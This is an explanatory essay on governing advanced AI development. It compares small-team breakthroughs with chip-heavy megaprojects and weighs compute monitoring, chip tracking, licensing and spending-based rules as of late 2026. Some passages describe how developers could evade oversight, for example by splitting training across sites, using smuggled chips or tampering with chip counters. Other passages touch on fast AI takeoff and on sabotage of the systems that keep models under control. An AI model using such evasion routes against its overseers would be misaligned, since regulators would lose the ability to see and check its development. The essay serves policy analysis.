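# Overseeing small-team breakthroughs and megaprojects on the way to advanced AI

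## Two routes to advanced AI and the four levers of oversight

Oversight of AI development covers the laws, inspections and informal rules that governments and others use to find out who is building the most capable AI systems, and to slow, change or stop that work. Advanced AI usually means systems that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Any plan for overseeing its development depends on a guess about where it will be developed. Most plans assume a very large company with huge data centers, but a minority of researchers expect a handful of people to find a better method that needs hardly any hardware. A government that prepares for one of these routes can fail to oversee the other, because counting chips won't reveal a small team that needs few of them, and vetting research papers does little about a company that has a million processors and publishes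 nothing.

### What each route looks like

A megaproject is a development effort by a company or state that needs a very large chip cluster, with capital and staff to match. Several are under way. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the company was heading for nearly 1.44 million GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI runs. To bring them fully online, it was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, with about the output of one large nuclear reactor. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, projects that this single site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents (the performance of that many Nvidia H100 chips) in the last quarter of 2028. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

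A small-team breakthrough is a new method that lets a few people reach advanced AI with far less computing power than the largest developers use. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's outline of this scenario, in which one AI system and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find and apply a big innovation in software architecture. For example, the team might be eight people in a rented office who have understood something about how brains learn that everyone else has missed. Their hardware might fit on a desk, since the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that a new kind of human-level AI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. They would use about as much electricity as any other small office, and regulators would not know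 about them.

As far as anyone knows, no small team has yet built advanced AI, so the case for the small-team route rests on argument. The case for the megaproject route rests partly on physical evidence, because satellites can photograph megaprojects under construction.

### The 2008 debate and Bostrom's question

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had this disagreement in blog posts in late 2008, before the clusters existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute republished the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest ability to far beyond human ability. In a local takeoff, one project gets far ahead of all the others, while in a global takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together as many firms trade improvements. Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without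 warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he read Yudkowsky as putting the chance above 10%.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968. Engelbart meant these as tools for building better tools, which is the loop that a local takeoff needs. But the team did not overtake its competitors, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community before they are any good. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence comes mostly from architecture, and architecture from a few deep insights. He added that improvements to one AI design are hard to transfer to another, so gains would stay with the project that made them. The two views differ on how "lumpy" AI is, which is Hanson's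 word for how much a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lumpier the product, the further the best competitor can get ahead. A small team can also keep a few crucial choices to itself.

Oversight came up only in passing. Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that maintaining security for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

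Hanson's alternative to the small team was the entire economy, not a megaproject. In a 2014 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a system good at innovating across many fields would need better versions of thousands of software modules, more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. That argument counts against a single company pulling far ahead as much as against an eight-person team doing so.

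The 2014 post was a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence*, published that year, asked how large the successful project would be and whether states would notice it. Bostrom thought software-based AI might come from a very large research programme, a small group or even a lone hacker. A small project was more likely to take the last step if most earlier progress was already public. States would probably want to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to succeeding, but they might not recognise that a breakthrough was coming. He also noted that a government tracking the leader may need to watch only the best-funded projects, while one trying to prevent anyone from doing the work would have to watch a great many small groups and individuals.

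Bostrom thought that projects needing a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor, but that AI research needs only a personal computer. That doesn't describe today's leading AI companies, though people who believe in a small-team breakthrough still expect it to come true. Bostrom suggested looking for capable researchers instead, since they can be traced through their papers, degrees and posts in online forums. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2014) was less sure this would work, because the leading hypertext researchers barely noticed Tim Berners-Lee creating a global hypertext system, and because the few people making progress on AI may be hard to pick out from the many who wrongly believe they are.

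### Training, compute and efficiency

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the parameters using large amounts of data until the outputs are good. Inference is running the trained model. Both use computing power, called compute, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses.

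An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but developers usually get well under half of that. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore keep 1,000 H100s busy for about a month. The New Mexico site, at its projected size, could in principle do the same work in under ten minutes. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like OpenAI's GPT-4 needed. They also estimate that the compute behind leading systems grew 350 million-fold over thirteen years.

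Chips are only part of it. Capability also depends on algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure for training it, and on the quality of the data. When either improves, a developer needs less compute for the same result. The factor by which the need falls is the efficiency gain. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI sets out the usual way to combine the two:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

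Suppose a new method brings a 10-fold gain. A run of 10^24 FLOP is then worth 10 × 10^24 = 10^25 FLOP under the old method. Read the other way, a capability that used to cost 10^25 FLOP now costs 10^24. (The post's best guess is that such gains have been running at around 10-fold a year, with a wide margin of error.)

Suppose the largest developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a small team trains with 10^23. If someone publishes a 10-fold efficiency gain, both can use it. The team can then build a better model than before, but the developer still has 1,000 times as much effective compute. To catch up, the team needs a 1,000-fold gain that the developer does not have. Some gains also depend on the size of the training run. A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose efficiency gain grows as more training compute is used. If a method gives a 3-fold gain on a small run and a 300-fold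 gain on a huge one, its inventors may see little benefit until someone with a large computing cluster adopts it.

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, so it moves over time. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as the skill to help with a dangerous weapon, falls over time, so a small team might reach that level long before it got near the frontier.

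### Compute needed and knowledge held

The two routes differ in how much compute the first advanced system needs and how many people know how to build it. These are separate quantities, so a single scale from big to small doesn't describe the routes well.

Bostrom gives the Manhattan Project's peak workforce as about 130,000, the vast majority of them construction workers or building operators, so the project's size is a poor guide to how many people understood the atomic bomb. Public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind secure internet traffic, cost far less to develop and needed no special plant. Even so, cryptographers in the British signals agency knew its two central ideas for several years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

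A pure megaproject needs a very large amount of compute, and its knowledge is spread across a large staff and often across rival firms. A pure small-team breakthrough involves little compute and few people. Real cases can mix the two.

A breakthrough could come from a small group inside a company that already has a huge cluster. Perhaps a dozen employees would understand the new method. An inspector would see the same buildings and power draw as the month before, even though the method running inside had changed completely.

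A small team can also rent its chips from a cloud provider. Renting a thousand H100s for a month is expensive but requires no construction, and the provider is the only outsider in a position to notice. Heim and colleagues point out that data centre operators know little about what their customers compute. Operators do know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. This information can help distinguish training from inference, since inference for customers needs constant traffic while training mostly reads data stored on site.

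A follower copies a published result rather than discovering something new. Many people have the necessary knowledge by then, and repeating the result may take less compute than the original did. Some followers start from a paper, and others from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled language model kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The capability lag is the number of months between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching it.

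These positions also shift with time. A discovery that starts with four people can spread to a thousand within a year through publication, job changes or theft, and the compute it needs will probably have dropped by then. A regime could therefore catch the first builder but miss later ones.

### Four levers

Governments and research communities have four main ways to act on these quantities. Compute monitoring tracks large concentrations of AI chips and the customers who use them. It is often paired with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply; 10^26 operations is a common figure. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Who needs a licence can depend on a compute threshold or on characteristics of the company, such as its research spending. Rules triggered by company characteristics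 are called entity-based regulation. Talent controls limit who may work on advanced AI, where and for whom. Publication norms are customs or rules about what researchers make public. Talent controls and publication norms can both serve as research restrictions, which are legal or voluntary limits on doing or publishing research that raises AI capability or efficiency.

| Lever | What it acts on | What the overseer must be able to see | Who must comply |
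|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | AI chips and data centres | Where large numbers of chips are, who uses them and for how long | Chip makers, data centre owners, cloud providers |
| Licensing | Developers and their models | Which organisations are training models that fall under the rule, and how those models perform in tests | Companies above the threshold |
| Talent controls | Researchers | Who has the relevant skills, and whom they work for | Individual researchers, employers, universities |
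| Publication norms | Papers, code and model parameters | What a result would enable, before it goes public | Authors, laboratories, journals, websites that host code and models |

Compute monitoring targets the first quantity, hardware, while talent controls and publication norms target the second. Licensing requires the overseer to know already whom to license, so in practice it depends on another lever, usually compute monitoring. The burden also changes down the table. Only a few companies make advanced chips, but a rule about papers applies to anyone who can post one online, including students, and its enforcers must judge an idea's importance before anyone has tried it at scale.

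People who study the problem hold roughly four positions on where oversight should act. Supporters of compute oversight want governments to monitor large computing clusters, because chips are the one input to AI that an outsider can find, count and withhold. Supporters of licensing want authority over developers, up to bringing the leading projects under government control. Those who expect a small team to build advanced AI first think both approaches target the wrong places, and that only control over research could stop such a team, if anything could. Others expect powerful AI to spread whatever the rules are, and would focus on making society able to withstand it.

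## The case for overseeing large computing clusters

To train a large AI model, a developer has to own or rent thousands of chips. Supporters of compute oversight base their case on that fact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case most fully. It argues that governments can control chips far more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Its nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere, shared this view but differed on which measures they would want.

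### Why chips rather than ideas

Controlling compute is useful only if compute makes a substantial difference to what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over five years at these rates, training compute grows about 1,000-fold, while the compute a dollar buys grows four- to sixfold. Developers made up the remaining difference, roughly 200-fold, by spending more and building bigger clusters.

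They were willing to pay because the results were fairly predictable. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's inputs and its errors, show errors falling smoothly as training compute, data and model size grow together. A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, adds that compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, but can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

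Chips also have properties that make them easier to regulate. Large clusters are detectable, because tens of thousands of chips draw up to dozens of megawatts and fill buildings as large as several football fields. Building one can cost billions of dollars, and the owner needs permits and a power supply. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are also countable, and because each type of chip has a known speed, a count gives an upper limit on how much computing the owner can do in a month.

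The last property is that very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that took decades and billions of dollars to develop and that only the Dutch company ASML builds. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design. A government that can influence these three companies can influence nearly the whole supply, and new companies can't replace them quickly.

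Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Countable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

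The ratings are their own judgement, though the reasons are easy to follow. Data and algorithms are information, which an owner can keep secret for a while. Once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking the original off a website doesn't remove the copies. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is different because its capacity is limited, and while one person is using that capacity nobody else can.

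Researchers are easier to find than algorithms but hard to measure. Citation counts are poor predictors of who will have the next good idea, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do to people because of what they know.

Sastry and colleagues think that waiting for a finished product and restricting its harmful uses, as regulators do in most industries, would come too late for the most dangerous models. Running a single copy of a finished model might take only a few dozen chips, so thieves could use a stolen one almost anywhere. A model can also do damage inside the company that built it, before any customer has seen it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on development as well as on use, and they see tracking chips as the most practical way to find out who is developing what.

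### What a threshold means in chips

Compute thresholds come as powers of ten, which are hard to picture. An H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in a real training run. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip delivers

4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^24 FLOP then needs 10^24 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 320 chips, and the number of chips grows in proportion to the threshold.

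Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, close to the average draw of an American home, so a cluster uses roughly as much electricity as the same number of homes as it has chips. The other columns below are based on round assumptions: a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, four servers per rack, and three square metres of floor for each rack and its share of the aisle.

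| Training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for the servers | Rent | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 megawatts | $1.4 million | 10 racks, 30 m² |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 megawatts | $14 million | 100 racks, 300 m² |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 41 megawatts | $140 million | 1,000 racks, 3,000 m² |

Cooling, storage and networking would add to all of these. Chips newer than the H100 do more work each, so a developer would need fewer of them.

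The smallest run fits in one room of an existing data centre. It would not show up in satellite images, and only whoever sold or rents out the chips is likely to notice it. At 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's duties for the most capable models begin, the cluster covers slightly more floor space than a tennis court. The electricity company would notice a 4-megawatt customer but would have no particular reason to suspect AI, since many data centres and factories use that much power.

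A 10^26 run is much harder to miss. Its cluster would fill most of a building and need as much power as a town of 32,000 homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. There are surely more now, but a small agency could manage even a list several times as long.

Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of this kind of oversight, because monitoring ordinary users would threaten their privacy and give governments too much power. A small team that rents 320 chips for three months might therefore be deliberately excluded.

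### Following a chip from the factory to the data centre

In a complete system, monitoring would begin when a chip leaves the factory. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry that lists the owner and location of every AI chip, with owners updating the entry at each resale. No such registry exists, though U.S. export licensing produces records of some sales to some countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, has extended this system up and down the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make advanced chips and the firms that package them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, covers overseas data centres that rent out significant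 amounts of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies with a US headquarters can avoid the five-country requirement, but the exporter must then report the sale.

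A sales record shows only where a chip was supposed to go, so someone has to check where it went. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to track chips. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the computer that contacted it.

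Nvidia's location verification tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but SpaceXAI alone is heading for more than ten times as many. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

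Congress may pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The Act was still a bill in early December 2026, but Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

People in the industry disagree publicly about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an account from Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that Nvidia's representatives said privately they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's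 decision two weeks later to require a similar tool from its own customers makes Foster's account easier to believe.

#### Customer checks

Most AI developers rent their chips, so the chip owner's name and address often don't reveal who is training a model. Cloud providers can find this out through know-your-customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering. The provider confirms who the customer is, who ultimately owns the customer's company and what it wants the chips for.

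Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware-related mechanisms by readiness. Ansari considers the providers' own billing records usable today, and describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so a provider might give the first warning at 3.5 million.

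Customer checks do exist in late 2026, but mainly to keep chips away from Chinese companies. The November rule requires data centres to check whether their customers have Chinese owners. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient screens out unauthorised remote users. Nvidia also has its own reasons to ask. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that neoclouds must name their customers before Nvidia will allocate them chips.

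None of these rules targets an American developer that rents from an American provider, but they show that a government can set a fairly low limit. Faisal gives the November rule's limit as 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that US export rules normally use, an H100 scores about 16,000, and the limit is around 750 chips. That many chips could do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which puts the limit between the first two rows of the table.

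#### Reports of large training runs

A developer can also tell the government what it is doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster of 32,000 chips could finish a 10^26 run in three months but would have fallen below the cluster threshold, so the government would have had to rely on the developer's report of the run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

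Ansari looked at the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three had relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud providers could also help check these figures. Classifier programs that analyze power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in those tests had no reason to hide anything, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who do.

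#### Meters on the chip

A meter built into each chip would make self-reporting much less important. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari thinks a determined owner could interfere with them.

More secure designs exist as proposals. One, by Petrie, spreads small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence once the allowance runs out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything going in and out. This is easier to protect, but there is no other safeguard if the processor fails or an attacker defeats it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the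 chip down.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further than metering by proposing that chips stop automatically at a fixed amount of training compute. All of this is still a proposal. Ansari cites an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If chipmakers started now, that would happen between 2032 and 2034.

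#### Inspection

Inspectors would come last, to check the records against what is in the building. They could count the chips, read the power meters and examine the logs. They could also use infrared cameras to look for undeclared sites, because a large data centre gives off detectable heat. High power use would not prove that a site was training AI, since climate simulations and financial models can also keep a supercomputer busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify such work as AI training.

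Facility inspections are one of the options in the Chip Security Act. The usual model for international inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites, but no equivalent exists for AI. Ansari argues that inspectors would need to be able to detect tampering afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do, but wouldn't need hardware that is impossible to tamper with.

In late 2026, a government has partial sales records, customer checks aimed at China and a location tool from the company that sells the chips. The parts of oversight that would let two rival countries verify each other's claims are the least developed. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated long enough for those parts to be ready.

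### Compute as a proxy for risk

Regulators care about danger, and FLOP is at best an indirect measure of it. The AI researcher Sara Hooker has made this argument most forcefully. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Risk also depends heavily on what people do with a model after training.

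Specialised models are the clearest case. A model for designing dangerous proteins that took no more training than AlphaFold 2 would fall far below every row of the table. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say that governments will need other tools for small, specialised systems.

Defenders of thresholds answer that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how this would work. The regulator sets the threshold just above the compute of the models it already understands. Developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The regulator restricts a model only if it fails these tests,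 and if the whole generation turns out to be safe, the regulator raises the threshold.

Without a filter, someone would have to run those tests on every new model, including thousands that could not be dangerous. Many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford this. Nobody can measure some other filters, such as the number of users, until the model is released.

This reply works well for harmless large models, since the only consequence is an unnecessary test. It works less well for dangerous small models, because nobody tests them and so nobody finds out that the filter missed them. The defence therefore depends on new dangers appearing first in the largest training runs. That is a reasonable assumption for general-purpose language models, because the best ones have consistently been those with the most training compute, as Transformer notes. Hooker's argument is a reason to doubt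 that this will continue.

The objection is stronger against a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prohibit all training runs above a threshold, which would make even harmless large models illegal. They prefer this to a rule based on tests because tests can only detect dangers that their designers thought of. They would use tests only to detect when a given ability can be reached with less computing power, so that an expert panel can lower the threshold.

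### Inference and the later stages of training

Thresholds date from a time when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that rules based on this approach would become less effective as companies turned to other methods. Some of these methods are used in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Others are used during inference, such as letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

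In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in a model that uses much more compute to answer each question. In the chip table, those amounts correspond to 32,000 and 320 H100s.

Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps for inference, towards the threshold. Counting training compute is fairly easy, and the EU's definition already adds up several stages. Inference is harder to count because it has no natural end. A model below the threshold at release could pass it a month later because many people use it.

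Besides applying a threshold to training runs, compute monitoring can also cover inference, the running of trained models. A provider can record chip-hours without knowing what the chips are doing, and the November 2026 rule counts the computing power that a data centre supplies, whether the customer uses it to train models or run them. Large-scale inference also takes large clusters. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its AI workload. Monitoring would therefore still detect a company that served millions of people, or ran thousands of AI agents at once, even if it trained its model with little compute.

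The objection holds for smaller users. Someone who obtains a finished model and runs it on a few dozen chips looks like any other small customer, and people can run a compressed version at home without being anyone's customer. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance will be less effective in these cases.

### Training across several sites, and smuggled chips

Much of the argument that large training runs are detectable depends on each run happening in one place. If developers could spread a run over many smaller sites without losing much efficiency, no single site would stand out. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine detection. Ansari adds that classifiers become less accurate when several providers share the work, and that each provider's records cover only its own customers.

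Transformer answers that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government about it, with a good chance that someone would eventually find out. This argument is persuasive for a listed company with thousands of employees, but much less so for a foreign government, which has no American regulator to fear and can order its staff to keep quiet.

Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. A developer would still have to buy or rent about 32,000 H100s for three months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and may need more if the sites work together less efficiently. Overseers would rely less on satellite images and more on records of sales and customers. Those records would have to be combined, which providers don't do at present.

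Smuggling makes registers of chips inaccurate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China. Inspectors who relied on a register to find a smuggled chip would visit the wrong building.

Location checks are the main reply, and they don't have to be very precise to be useful. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, wants to know which country a chip ends up in, and an error of 20 miles is usually small enough for that. It is too large to separate Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, a few miles away, and Singapore and Malaysia are both on the November rule's list of places with a high risk of diversion. The checks also depend on the operator running the software. A buyer of smuggled chips wouldn't run it, but the tool could still reveal that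 chips had stopped reporting from the data centre where they belonged.

How much missing chips matter depends on the size of the cluster a government is worried about. A few hundred would be enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run, while a 10^26 FLOP run would take a hundred times as many, all delivered to people who could power and connect them. Monitoring that misses some chips can therefore still work against the largest projects. But without a registry, no government can say how many chips are missing.

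## The case for licensing developers or bringing them under government

A government can use chip records to find out who is training a large model, but the records don't give it any power to stop the work. Supporters of licensing want an authority to have that power before a dangerous model exists, and to apply it to the organisation that builds the model. Unlike a model, the organisation has an address, a bank account and directors, and it decides what to train, who can use it and when to release it.

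### From registration to revocation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known proposal. Its 24 contributors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were worried about general-purpose models whose abilities could cause severe harm. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and a model can spread quickly once it exists. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week people had posted the parameters on public websites. A regulator that can only issue fines afterwards can do little in such a case, whereas a licensing regulator can require the developer to show beforehand that it should be allowed to proceed.

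Anderljung and colleagues describe the parts of a system but leave open exactly how to assemble them. The parts would work roughly as follows, in order.

Under a licensing system, a developer would register with a regulator and report what it is building. It would need a development licence before it starts training. The licence might require protection against theft, a log of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A few other activities already need approval this early. Americans who build experimental aircraft must get a special certificate before testing them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and admit inspectors.

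Next, the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. Nuclear engineers call this kind of demonstration a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anderljung and colleagues call their version a risk assessment. It covers which dangerous abilities the model has and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The evidence comes from tests during and just after training. Outside experts also try to make the model misbehave, and they need enough access and time because a shallow audit can give false reassurance.

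The decision on release depends on the test results. If severe harm looks extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions. If the tests leave real doubt, it might release the model but monitor it closely for perhaps 12 months. If some uses are dangerous, it has to block them and may have to check its customers' identities. If the danger is severe and nobody can reliably contain it, the developer is not allowed to release the model and should consider deleting it.

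After release, the regulator can demand information, visit sites and order audits. People may find new ways to get more out of the model, so important discoveries lead to a new assessment. A developer that breaks the rules can lose its licence, as a bank can.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought these measures might be too strict for the models of the time. They wanted licensing only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. By June 2026, the US government considered one company's models dangerous enough to restrict.

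The proposal does not exempt a lab for having only 20 people. It applies to general-purpose models that could be dangerous, although Anderljung and colleagues suggest using compute to identify likely candidates at first. A regulator would have difficulty finding a small lab that rents its chips and never applies for a licence. The lab would be breaking the law, but the regulator would have no application to alert it and no reason to inspect. Anderljung and colleagues also want legal protection for whistleblowers. A tip from an employee may be the likeliest way for a regulator to hear about a small lab, but a team of 20 people who believe in their work includes few potential informants.

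### Regulating companies by what they spend

A licensing scheme needs a rule for which developers must have a licence. As an illustration, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 H100s for a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems at the time.

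Their main complaint about FLOP thresholds is that training methods keep changing. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that had learned to reason at length before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is also getting harder to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the compute that another model used to write the training data, or the wasted part of a run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy. A company might also use a large model to discover a much more efficient design, then train the next model below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle all these questions, but states would probably answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to game each answer.

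Spending is a steadier measure, because a company that moves its money from pretraining to reinforcement learning is still spending it. People would also argue over what counts as AI research, but companies already have accountants and auditors to settle such arguments, and legislators find budgets easier to follow than training methods.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a foreign spy stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that keep the company's models under control. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, it makes sense for drug regulators to approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

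This approach works well for a breakthrough inside a giant company. If a dozen employees find a new method, the company is already under supervision, whatever the method is and however little compute it needs. The rules could require the company to guard the discovery and tell the regulator about a big jump in capability.

An independent lab, by contrast, could employ twenty people at $1 million a year each and rent chips for a 10^24 FLOP run for $1.4 million. The total would be a little over $21 million, or about 2% of the trigger. A spending test can still work when large companies move money around internally, but it fails if the work becomes cheap, which is what a small-team breakthrough would mean.

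Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous systems. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat models well behind the frontier if those models became able to help make biological weapons. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient and keep the rules for the biggest firms, which would still have the most advanced systems. A small firm that overtook the frontier would be harder to deal with, because the most capable system would then belong to a firm that wasn't supervised.

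### The law in December 2026

No government has enacted a full licensing system, but several rules contain parts of one. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to a 20-person lab with no revenue that rents 320 H100s for three months, enough for 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Status | Who falls under it | The 20-person lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission designates a model | Basic duties if it offers the model in the EU; stricter ones only after designation |
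| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers that train above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Same tests as California | No |
| US voluntary framework | Unpublished | Developers of models that pass a classified level of hacking ability, if they take part | Only if its model qualifies and it volunteers |
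| US export control letters | Lifted for Anthropic, but the government could send more | Any company the Commerce Department names | Yes, if the department knows about it |

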